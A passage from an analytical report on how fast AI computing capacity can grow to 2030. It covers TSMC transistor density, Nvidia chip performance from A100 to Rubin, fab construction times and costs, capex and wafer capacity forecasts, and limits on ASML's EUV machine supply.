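TSMC puts the density gain of N3E over N5 at about 1.6-fold for logic alone but 1.3-fold for a mixed chip, because memory and analog circuits shrank much less. A typical cell of on-chip memory (SRAM) stores one bit in six tightly packed transistors. Designers have spent decades compacting this layout, so it has little spare room left. Its transistors also have to match closely for the bit to stay stable, and random variation between transistors gets worse as they shrink. Logic circuits offer more ways to save space, such as rearranging the wires between transistors. Analog circuits, such as those that send signals off the chip, have to handle voltages and currents that are set outside the chip and don't fall when the node changes.

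If a chip is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog, and only the logic shrinks 1.6-fold, the new chip needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 81% of the old area, so density rises only 1.23-fold. Density could at most double without shrinking the memory and analog, however small the logic became. TSMC's actual 1.3-fold gain means that the memory and analog half shrank a little too.

Memory has since begun to shrink again. TSMC reports about 38 million bits per square millimetre for its densest memory on N2, a little under 20% more than before. For A14, the overall density gain of 1.2-fold is close to the 1.23-fold gain for logic, which implies that the memory and analog half shrinks roughly 1.17-fold.

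The unequal shrinking also makes headline densities misleading. Analysts using the usual formula, which leaves out memory and analog circuits, assumed 171 million transistors per square millimetre for N5. Angstronomics argues that this figure is itself too high, and none of the real chips it checked reached it. The H100, made on a variant of N5, has about 98 million per square millimetre, and the B200, made on a later variant, has about 130 million.

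### Where the rest came from: A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's AI chips have improved much faster than 1.13-fold a year. The speeds below are Nvidia's ratings for dense arithmetic, in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the figures for Rubin are preliminary.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node family | N7 | N5 | N5 | N3 |
| Main processor dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
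| Area of those dies (mm²) | 826 | 814 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Transistors (billion) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit speed | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed | 0.62 | 2.0 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit speed | – | – | 10 | 35 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 2,300 |

These dies are all close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print, so a wafer holds about the same number of each, and speed per die is a good proxy for speed per wafer. With 60 working dies per wafer, an A100 wafer would yield about 19 H100e, an H100 wafer 60, a B200 wafer 76 and a Rubin wafer 265. Rubin also has separate, smaller dies for input and output, which add about a fifth to its silicon area if Dean's estimate of the total is right.

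Moore's method of 1975 works well here too. The 8-bit speed of a chip is the number of dies, times the transistors on each die, times the speed per transistor:

| Step | Total gain per chip | More dies | More transistors per die | More speed per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1× | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.5× | 2× | 1.3× | 0.97× |
| B200 to Rubin | 3.5× | 1× | 1.6× | 2.2× |

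Adding dies to a package does not save wafers. A B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but it uses twice the silicon, so a wafer of B200s yields only 1.26 times as much computation as a wafer of H100s. A second die helps in other ways, mainly because the two halves exchange data much faster than separate chips could.

With the H100, Nvidia doubled the arithmetic each processing block does per clock cycle, fitted 22% more blocks on the die, and ran them at a 30% higher clock speed. The new manufacturing node made room for the extra circuits and helped raise the clock speed, but the doubling came from Nvidia's decision to devote more of the chip to multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models.

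Rubin's jump came instead from Nvidia designing the chip around narrow number formats. Its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the B200's, while its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times the B200's, exactly in line with the increase in transistors. On Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic is more than four times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on the H100 and B200. Dean expected Rubin to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. It fell a third short of that, but easily beat his trend when measured in H100-equivalents.

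The annual gain in speed per die depends heavily on the number format and the years compared. From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per die grew about 1.36-fold a year, almost the same as Dean's 1.35, but most of that gain came with the H100. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per die grew 1.19-fold a year and 8-bit speed grew 1.45-fold. Counting Rubin's extra dies lowers those rates to about 1.14 for 16-bit and 1.39 for 8-bit.

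A Rubin die can also draw nearly three times as much power as an A100 die, and some of its added speed depends on that extra power. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog summary of research by SemiAnalysis, gives gains in 8-bit speed per watt of 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. These gains are consistent with the ratings above. At 16 bits, however, Rubin at its maximum power is about a sixth slower per watt than the B200.

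### Which gains can repeat

Halving the number of bits used to store each number is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. A multiplier circuit needs roughly a quarter of the area when its numbers have half as many bits, and each number needs half as much wiring and memory traffic, but chipmakers have usually only doubled the speed with each halving. Some developers already use 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. A 2-bit number can take only four, so at most one more halving is possible, and it may lose too much accuracy to be useful.

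H100-equivalents count only 8-bit operations, so they exclude gains from moving from 8 to 4 bits. They still include gains from dividing the die differently between number formats, which raised Rubin's rating. Nvidia can repeat this only while its chips have 16-bit circuitry worth giving up, and some training calculations still need that circuitry.

Design in the broader sense has more room. *Defying Moore* tries to isolate how much of the gain in AI chips comes from manufacturing alone. Its model divides a program's running time into shares limited by arithmetic (r_c), by memory bandwidth (r_bw) and by delays (r_l), and speeds up each share by its own factor s:

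speedup = 1 ÷ (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

For a language model, the shares of running time are 64%, 26% and 10%. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm would make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs 2.2 times as fast. But the whole program would run at best 2.9 times as fast, because the 26% of the time limited by bandwidth to outside memory does not depend on the processor's node. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45-fold, or about 1.1-fold a year between 2018 and 2022.

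The article finds that Galileo, a 12 nm chip specialised for AI, could outperform the A100 and H100. Galileo is a simulated design, and it avoids many of the compromises of a chip that has to run every customer's software. But Nvidia's record also suggests that better design can repeatedly raise performance, though at irregular intervals. The H100 and Rubin each roughly doubled the speed per transistor, whereas the B200 did not raise it.

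New nodes are the most dependable source of gains in computation per wafer, and TSMC has published dates and figures for them up to 2029. But they reach AI chips late. Rubin started shipping about three years after N3E entered production, and Rajendiran (2026), in *The Shift to System-Level AI Drives Next-Generation Silicon*, still describes the N3 family as the backbone of high-performance computing.

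### Dearer wafers

Each new node takes more processing steps and costlier machines, so TSMC charges more for the wafer. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a 12 nm wafer and 24% more than a 5 nm one. The cost of a transistor depends on which grows faster, price or density:

cost per transistor = price of a wafer ÷ transistors on a wafer

By the article's estimates, the cost of a transistor halved between 12 nm and 3 nm, but nearly all of the fall came early, and the step from 5 nm to 3 nm saved only 4%. The 4% figure is uncertain, because the wafer prices and areas in the same table imply a saving of about 21%. But Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, uses estimates by International Business Strategies, a consultancy, to argue that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28 nm node, and has risen since. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer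 prices, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement.

On the newest nodes, even a modest increase in wafer price can make each transistor more expensive. This happens on a typical mixed chip if an N2 wafer costs over 15% more than an N3E wafer. For A16 compared with N2P, the break-even increase is only 7% to 10%.

Rising wafer prices matter little for AI chips. At $20,000 for a wafer with 60 good dies, the two dies in a B200 cost about $670, under 2% of the chip's price of roughly $37,000. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price of a B200 would rise by about 2%. A maker of cheap phones has much more reason to stay on an older node. Rising wafer prices end Moore's Law in its original sense, as a law about cost, but they do little to stop AI companies from buying the newest chips.

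### Is Moore's Law dead?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said for years that Moore's Law is dead. The claim suits Nvidia, which sells chip design, but the slowing growth in TSMC's transistor density figures largely supports it.

Constantin adds physical reasons to the argument about cost. A transistor needs less energy to switch as it gets smaller, and eventually that energy is so low that random heat can flip it. She cites a 2015 estimate that this happens with silicon gates 4 to 5 nm long, and expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. TSMC's node names don't show how close it is, because the "3" in N3 is not the length of any part of the transistor. Constantin also quotes a forecast by Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's roadmap group, that lithography will reach its limits around 2029. But TSMC plans to make every node through 2029 with its current type of EUV machine, so at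 least one option for improving lithography is still available.

Veedrac, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued the opposite in late 2021. Transistor density had grown at a steady exponential rate for fifty years, despite repeated predictions that this growth was about to stop. The industry's roadmap at the time implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre around 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips in 2021. Beyond that, manufacturers could stack layers of logic, as they already do with flash memory. A hundred layers at the 2028 density would put roughly 100 trillion transistors in a block 30 mm wide and 4 mm thick. The block would still contain about two billion atoms for every transistor. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* summarises the argument as saying that density could improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works.

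The main objection in the comments concerned energy. If density doubles and energy per operation stays the same, a chip either produces twice as much heat or leaves half its transistors idle. Veedrac replied that processors run well past their most efficient speed, so a designer can run the extra transistors at a lower clock speed and still get more computation from the chip. This works, but only up to a point, as Veedrac conceded. Power per die has nearly tripled since the A100, which suggests that the commenter had identified the harder constraint.

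Veedrac reviewed the argument four years later and found parts of it weaker. The densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than the first 5 nm chips, on-chip memory had hardly shrunk, and the industry had postponed one of its targets for finer wiring from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac judged that the evidence fitted both views but favoured the one in which Moore's Law is in trouble. Specialisation had made AI chips so much faster that the contribution of density was hard to discern.

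Through 2030, how fast transistor density rises matters more than how far it is from the physical limits. At 7% a year, density rises only 1.3-fold in four years, so the industry would use only a small part of even a 20-fold margin. The room for further gains that Veedrac describes may well exist, but nothing in TSMC's plans reaches it by 2030.

### The gain per wafer to 2030

Much of the improvement between 2026 and 2030 already exists in Nvidia's Rubin chips, because Nvidia still sold mostly Blackwell chips for most of 2026. A wafer of Rubins yields 2.9 to 3.5 times as many H100e as a wafer of Blackwell B200s. The lower figure counts the input and output dies as leading-edge silicon, and the higher one leaves them out.

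The next gain depends on which node the chips use. If AI chips keep arriving about three years after their node, A16 is a reasonable guess for most of the chips Nvidia sells in 2030. Multiplying TSMC's figures for each step from Rubin's version of N3 to A16 gives about 1.2 to 1.3 times the density and a similar gain in speed, for a combined gain of 1.4 to 1.6 times. A wafer would then yield 4.1 to 5.6 times as many H100e as in 2026, or growth of 1.42- to 1.54-fold a year. In 16-bit operations, where Rubin improved much less, the same calculation gives only 1.17- to 1.26-fold a year.

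The first range is too high for the industry as a whole, because Nvidia accounts for only a little over 60% of the world's AI compute and other designers may not match Rubin's gain in 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit range is probably too low, since developers are doing more of their work in narrower formats. A fair range for 2026 to 2030 is therefore a gain of 1.2- to 1.45-fold a year per wafer, with Dean's 1.35 as a sensible central value. Over four years, the same number of wafers would yield 2.1 to 4.4 times as much computation.

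Most of this gain will probably come by 2028, as Rubin replaces Blackwell. After that, new nodes alone would increase computation per wafer only about 1.1-fold a year. Sustaining 1.35-fold annual growth would require speed per transistor to double again within about four years. Nvidia has achieved such a doubling twice since 2020.

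## Building new fabs

Better designs get more computation from each wafer, but making many more wafers requires new fabs, which are slow to build. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Nearly all the leading-edge wafers that chip designers can buy before 2028 will therefore come from fabs that already exist or are under construction.

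### From decision to full output

Before building a new fab, TSMC forecasts demand by asking its customers, and the cloud companies that buy from those customers, what they will need several years ahead. If it decides to build, it has to find a large plot with dependable supplies of electricity and water, and get permits for construction, emissions and chemicals.

Builders then put up the shell, which has to be stiff enough to protect machines that align patterns to within a few nanometres from vibration. Inside, they fit out the cleanroom, a production hall where the air is heavily filtered because a single speck of dust can ruin a die. Technicians move in the machines, which the industry calls tools, and connect each one to power, gases, cooling water and exhaust. Engineers then qualify the line by running test wafers until its defect rates match those of an existing fab. Each round of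 corrections is slow because a leading-edge wafer takes about three months or more to go through all its steps. The fab starts volume production only after the line is qualified, and then adds tools and wafers month by month.

The fabs at TSMC's Arizona site were at different stages in January 2026, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The first had been producing chips since late 2024. The second fab's building was finished, but its tools had not yet been installed. The third was under construction, and TSMC was applying for permits for the fourth.

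Output is still far below its full level when volume production starts. TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but it accounted for only 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third.

Developing a new site takes much longer than adding a building to an existing one. The planned dates below come from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, as reported in 张's *台积电法说会*.

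| Fab | Announced | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | late 2024 | about 4½ years |
| Arizona, second fab (N3) | December 2022 | third quarter of 2027, planned | about 4¾ years |
| Tainan, Taiwan, additional N3 fab | October 2026 | first half of 2028, planned | about 1½ years |

Tainan already has N3 lines, so TSMC does not have to open a new site, train a workforce from nothing or attract suppliers. The company may also have begun some of the groundwork before the announcement. A reasonable rule of thumb is about two years for such an expansion and three to five for a new site.

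These times apply to a process that already works. A new node such as A14 takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, according to Wei in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### What a fab costs in Taiwan and in Arizona

TSMC does not publish the cost of individual fabs, but its Arizona plans allow a rough estimate. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would pay for perhaps four or more plants, including packaging plants, which would be an average of at most $25 billion each.

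The same fab would be cheaper in Taiwan. On TSMC's January 2023 earnings call, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States. But tools make up most of a fab's cost, and their makers sell them worldwide at broadly similar prices. If buildings and facilities account for a fifth of the cost in Taiwan, the whole fab would cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much in the United States.

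TSMC has since gained experience in Arizona, and Wei said in January 2026 that the defect density there was almost equal to Taiwan's. Costs are still higher, though, and the company expects overseas fabs to take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) in 2026, and 3 to 4 points in later years, as more US fabs start up. TSMC can easily afford this with a gross margin of about 66%, but the time it takes to build in Arizona is a greater drawback for AI compute.

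### Why wafers are short

TSMC's capex peaked at about $36 billion in 2022, then fell to about $30 billion in 2023 and slightly less in 2024. It didn't pass the 2022 peak until 2025, when it reached $40.9 billion. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay in a technology newsletter, attributes today's shortage to the lower spending in 2023 and 2024. Cloud companies were sharply increasing their spending, but the essay argues that TSMC did not believe in the boom.

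The explanation fits the construction times, since a fab started in 2023 or 2024 would be producing now. But TSMC's caution is easier to criticise in hindsight. Its N5 and N3 lines were not always full in those years, so it had little reason to build more.

Spending more now cannot quickly make up for it. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that TSMC was spending it mainly for supply in 2028 and 2029. One reason is cleanroom space. A chipmaker can sometimes get a tool sooner by paying more, but it needs a finished cleanroom to put the tool in, and building one takes about two years even at an existing site. When an analyst on TSMC's April call described cleanroom space as a constraint on adding capacity quickly, Wei replied that TSMC was speeding up both the cleanrooms and the tool purchases.

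Until its new fabs open, TSMC has to produce more in its existing ones. It is converting N5 tools to N3, shifting work among N7, N5 and N3 lines, and raising the output of every fab. It also plans to close two old fabs that process smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production. Rißka reports in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that TSMC also plans to upgrade even older lines to at least N5 or its variant N4 and send some of their equipment to a fab in Germany.

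These measures help AI chipmakers more than they increase the total supply of advanced wafers. Converting a line from N5 to N3 yields more N3 wafers but fewer N5 wafers, so the conversion by itself adds nothing to a count that includes both nodes. Upgrading a line older than 7 nm adds to the count. Productivity gains also add to it, but only slightly. Wei credited the use of AI in TSMC's own fabs with an improvement of 1% or 2%.

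Chipmaking tools are also scarce. Wei told reporters in June 2026 that TSMC could not get enough equipment for advanced chips, and that toolmakers blamed component shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion because the company plans with toolmakers well in advance, but in October he acknowledged that tool supply was tight.

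### The cost of an idle fab

TSMC had $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, so it could afford to build faster. It holds back because most of a fab's cost is fixed once the tools are installed. TSMC records that cost as depreciation over the tools' expected life, and the charge is the same whether the fab is full or empty.

Suppose that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs $400 million and the chipmaker writes it off over five years. Depreciation is then $80 million a year. At full capacity the line makes 12,000 wafers a year, so depreciation is about $6,700 per wafer. If orders fall by half, it rises to about $13,300 per wafer. These are round numbers for illustration, but a foundry (a company that makes chips for others) can go from large profits to losses in this way without spending more. Spare capacity also weakens its bargaining position on price.

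N3 shows roughly how long a fab has to stay busy. It entered production at the end of 2022, and TSMC expected it to reach the company's average gross margin only in the second half of 2026. The first N3 tools will be fully depreciated in 2027, after about five years of use. On the same schedule, a fab that TSMC approves in 2026 would start production around 2028, and its first tools would be fully depreciated around 2033. TSMC therefore needs to be confident of demand well into the 2030s. A fab may recover its cost sooner while chips are scarce and prices high, but TSMC cannot count on a shortage lasting that long.

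Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. He has since grown more confident and expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip on the way. He believes each customer gives him an honest demand forecast, but says the forecasts cannot all come true. For example, two companies may expect to win the same business and both ask for the wafers to supply it. TSMC therefore also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, including their buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

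Stratechery accepts that this caution is rational for TSMC but argues that it moves the risk to the cloud companies, which will lose sales if demand is strong in 2028 and TSMC has built too little. The essay concludes that only a credible rival would make TSMC invest more.

Events since January only partly support this. TSMC raised its 2026 capex budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and Wei gave growing demand as the main reason and more expensive tools as the second. In April he said that TSMC planned capacity for its customers and not because of competitors, but in July he said that it always took competition into account. TSMC's capex is also growing only about as fast as its sales. It spent 34% of its revenue on capex in 2025, and its latest forecasts for 2026 imply about 35%.

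### The expansion plans

SEMI's forecast of June 2025 is the most useful count of future capacity, because it is in wafers and covers all manufacturers. It puts capacity at 7 nm and below at these levels:

| Year | Wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 850,000 | – |
| 2025 | 982,000 | 15% |
| 2026 | 1.16 million | 18% |
| 2028 | 1.4 million | about 10% a year from 2026 |

SEMI gives the total increase as 69%, or about 14% a year, which implies that the unrounded figure for 2028 is closer to 1.44 million. It expected capacity growth to slow to 10% or 11% a year after 2026. Chipmakers have raised their plans most for those later years, so that part of the forecast is probably too low.

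SEMI's October 2026 figures show the same trend in dollars and numbers of fabs. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs will rise 31% in 2026 to $149 billion and reach $227 billion in 2029. 박's *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러* (2026), a Korean report on the same outlook, adds that construction spending will grow from $47.5 billion in 2026 to $63.3 billion in 2027 and $68.4 billion in 2028. Thirteen new fabs or production lines start up in 2026, and 23 will in 2027.

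SEMI also counts nearly 89 fabs that companies are planning or building for 2026 to 2030 (Han 2026, *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*). None of these figures converts directly into leading-edge wafers. The spending covers memory and older nodes as well as advanced logic, and part of its growth is inflation.

TSMC matters most for AI. It planned nine construction phases for 2026, each a building or section of a larger fab complex. By October it had nearly 20 plants under construction. Over the next few years it intends to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, but these include packaging plants, which add no wafer capacity. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its planned size, but it is now adding four N3 fabs, two in Tainan and one each in Arizona and Japan. Their start dates range from the first half of 2027 to 2028.

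In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capex budget for the year unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. It had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend over $19 billion in the last quarter to reach even the bottom of its budget range. Its highest quarterly spending so far in 2026 was $15.7 billion, so some of the money may slip into 2027. For 2027, 张 cites capex estimates of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

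A dollar of capex buys less capacity at newer process nodes. TSMC says the equipment and buildings needed to make 1,000 wafers a month cost substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost more still for A14.

### How a node can grow 70% and the total far less

TSMC plans to expand N2 and A16 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. This is compatible with SEMI's 14% for total capacity, because a new node starts small and most of the total belongs to older nodes that grow slowly.

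Suppose TSMC's 2026 capacity for N5 and newer nodes is 100, of which N2 makes up 15. (N2 brought in about 12% of revenue from these nodes in the third quarter and was still growing quickly.) Over two years, growth of 70% a year would take N2 and A16 from 15 to 43, and growth of 10% a year would take N5 and N3 together from 85 to 103. The total would reach 146, which is growth of 21% a year.

SEMI's world total also includes 7 nm lines and other manufacturers, which lowers the growth rate further. SEMI forecasts that capacity at 2 nm and below will grow from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028, or at least 36% a year. The rest of the total will grow from about 780,000 to 900,000, or less than 5% a year.

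When an analyst asked in July whether the plan for 70% yearly growth still held, Wei said the number was now bigger but gave no figure. In October he said that yearly capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027. That would fit the old plan too, since growth of 70% a year multiplies capacity by 2.9 in two years, and a doubling in 2027 would leave 1.45-fold growth for 2028. His July answer is therefore better evidence that TSMC has raised the plan.

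### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

SEMI's count already includes Samsung and Intel, so adding all their fabs to its total would count them twice. Only capacity beyond what SEMI assumed in mid-2025 would be extra, and little of that can arrive soon.

Most of Samsung's fabs make memory, and Rißka argues that the company lacks the logic capacity to replace TSMC even if its technology catches up. Samsung's new fab in Texas was close to completion in mid-2026, with the first chips due from 2027. Its AI business includes making the LPU, an inference chip, for Nvidia and manufacturing deals with Tesla. Wei called Samsung's aim of catching up within ten years a pipe dream, since it had set the same goal 20 years ago. He is hardly neutral, but Samsung has not caught up so far.

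Intel opened a modern fab in Arizona in October 2025 for its 18A process. But in February 2025 it had delayed its larger expansion, moving the start of its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031. Customers also hesitate to leave TSMC. Wei estimates that a designer needs two to three years to prepare a product for a new process and another one to two to ramp it up. By that estimate, an AI company that chose Intel in 2026 would get chips in quantity around 2030.

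Terafab is Elon Musk's plan to build his own very large chip factory. As of October 2026, it had no working production line. TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such fab. TSMC had also sent a team to assess sites in Texas.

A fab that Terafab began in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031 on Wei's schedule of three to five years. A newcomer would also have to develop or license a manufacturing process, which could take longer than building the fab. A deal with TSMC would provide a process, but the wafers might then replace some that TSMC would have made elsewhere. The tools would come from the same suppliers in either case. Terafab could affect wafer supply in 2030 at the earliest, so forecasts for earlier years should leave it out.

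### The price of speed

Economists have a standard way to represent the difficulty of expanding quickly. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) use it in *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI affects the economy and how economic growth in turn pays for more AI. The model includes adjustment costs, which are extra costs that rise more than proportionally with the speed of investment. In a textbook version, a company with capacity K that adds an amount I pays

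cost = I + (φ/2) × I²/K

where φ sets how severe the penalty is, and one unit of capacity costs 1 when there is no hurry. If φ is 2 and the company has 100 units, adding 15 in a year costs 17.25, a surcharge of 15%. Adding 100 costs 200, a surcharge of 100%. Doubling capacity in one year is thus far more expensive than reaching the same size over five.

The penalty stands for things like overtime, higher tool prices and inexperienced staff. Without these adjustment costs, a model would unrealistically predict that investors build a gigantic stock of chips as soon as AI looks profitable, instead of spreading the investment over several years. Wei said that TSMC now pays inflated prices for its tools, which is a small real example of such costs.

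A fixed ceiling describes the next two years better than a smooth cost curve, which implies that a company can buy any speed if it pays enough. No price would produce a new cleanroom in time for 2027. In later years, chipmakers and their suppliers can respond to high prices by building more, so a rising cost curve becomes the better description.

### Wafer growth to 2030

SEMI's forecast stops at 2028 and predates TSMC's largest budget increases. A rough calculation can bring it up to date. By SEMI's count, the industry adds an average of 155,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2025 and 2026. TSMC's capex two years earlier was about $30 billion a year. Suppose that the world's additions keep following TSMC's capex with a two-year delay, and that each unit of capacity now costs 1.5 times as much:

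capacity added = 155,000 × (TSMC capex two years earlier ÷ $30 billion) ÷ 1.5

The cost factor of 1.5 is a guess, since TSMC says only that the cost is substantially higher. The central column below uses $62 billion for TSMC's capex in 2026 and $80 billion a year for 2027 and 2028. The range comes from varying the cost factor between 1.25 and 2 and the 2027 and 2028 capex between $75 billion and $90 billion a year.

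| Year | Growth in capacity, 7 nm and below | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 9–15% |
| 2028 | 16% | 13–19% |
| 2029 | 18% | 14–23% |
| 2030 | 15% | 12–19% |

This method gives average growth in leading-edge capacity of about 15% a year from 2026 to 2030, with a range of 12% to 19%. That is close to SEMI's 14%, even though TSMC's budget has doubled since 2024, because capacity is becoming more expensive and each year's additions are measured against a larger total. The method is crude because it uses TSMC's spending as a guide to the whole industry's and assumes that toolmakers can deliver. It also measures capacity rather than output, which lags while a new fab ramps up. If only N5 and newer nodes count as leading-edge, growth is around 20% a year until 2028.

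The new capacity for 2027 is nearly settled. It will come from N2 lines that are already ramping up and from the N3 fabs in Tainan and Arizona. TSMC can gain or lose a few months on these, but it can't add another fab in time. Most of the new capacity for 2028 is settled too. The extra Tainan fab that TSMC announced in October 2026 is due in the first half of 2028, and an expansion approved much later than that announcement would come too late for 2028.

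TSMC can still raise output in 2029 by approving expansions of existing sites during 2027, but a new site chosen then would probably be too late. To raise output in 2030, it has until about 2028 to approve expansions, and until about 2027 to start on new sites if construction goes quickly.

These deadlines apply only to increases in output. Wei says the schedule in Arizona depends on the market and customers' demand, so TSMC could leave a finished fab shell without tools if orders weakened. Decisions already made limit wafer output through most of 2028, but TSMC might not reach that limit.

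## Lithography machines as a limit on new capacity

A new fab can't make wafers until its tools arrive, and the EUV lithography machine is probably the hardest of them to get. At the ground-breaking of TSMC's fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, the company's CEO, Wei, joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share because toolmakers "did not give us enough tools", according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). But ASML had already said in October that it would not be able to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*.

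### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A lithography machine works much like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture. The fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film. The machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a small rectangle of the wafer, then repeats this on the next rectangle until it has covered the wafer. Other tools then develop the film and etch or deposit material where the film has gaps.

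The finest line the machine can print depends on its light and optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ NA

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k reflects the quality of the rest of the process. With k at 0.3, the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35, print features as small as about 43 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm.

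Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm is hard to make and steer. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 a second, and turns each into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and be steered with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

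A chip has dozens of patterned layers. Fabs use DUV machines for the coarser layers and EUV machines for the finest, of which an N3 wafer has roughly 20. Each layer needs its own pass through a machine, with etching, deposition and cleaning in between. An EUV machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour can therefore support only about five finished N3 wafers an hour.

### One maker and its suppliers

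ASML needed about two decades and several billion euros to turn EUV from a laboratory technique into a production tool. Nikon and Canon, its rivals in older lithography, gave up on EUV during that time. A newcomer would have to repeat most of that work and would also need suppliers that now build for ASML.

Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors, which it must polish to within a fraction of a nanometre and coat with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that hits the tin, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source around it. These companies need specialised equipment and experienced staff to increase output, and for years they had little reason to prepare for a doubling of orders.

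ASML is short of assembly capacity, however, and its suppliers may not be limiting it for now. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor, according to another Reuters report, KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*. ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, but the first phase will not open until 2029. Until then, it has to assemble machines faster in its existing buildings.

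### How many machines ASML will ship

ASML has raised its plans several times in 2026. In April, RTÉ reported that the company expected to ship 60 standard EUV machines that year, 25% more than in 2025, and to have capacity for 80 in 2027. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) shows that by July the 2026 figure was about 65, and ASML planned to add 30% in each of the next two years. That would bring the total to about 110 machines in 2028, and the company is now looking for perhaps a dozen more.

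Adding up ASML's annual sales since 2018 gives a fleet of roughly 300 machines at the end of 2025. The figures for 2029 below are an assumption, with shipments between 110 and 140:

| Year | EUV machines shipped | Total at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | about 300 |
| 2026 | about 65 | 365 |
| 2027 | 80–85 | 445–450 |
| 2028 | 110–122 | 555–572 |
| 2029 | 110–140 | 665–712 |

Shipments more than double between 2025 and 2028, but the fleet grows by only 22% to 24% a year. Not all of that growth goes into making more processors, because newer nodes use more EUV layers and memory makers' purchases of machines are growing faster than logic makers'. In July ASML expected its 2026 system sales to grow more than 75% for memory and more than 25% for advanced logic, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

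If memory's share of all EUV exposures rises from 25% to 35% over four years, and the average logic wafer needs 3% more exposures each year, a fleet growing 23% a year could support growth of about 15% a year in logic wafers. The estimates based on construction schedules and budgets were about 15% for all capacity at 7 nm and below, and around 20% for N5 and newer nodes. Because the two limits are close, TSMC would gain little from finishing its cleanrooms early if the machines for them still arrived on the old schedule.

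Fabs can take up to a year to qualify newly installed tools and ramp up output, according to a Nikkei report summarised by TrendForce (2025). The lithography machines installed by the end of 2029 are therefore a fair guide to what fabs can make in 2030.

### Why ASML doesn't build more

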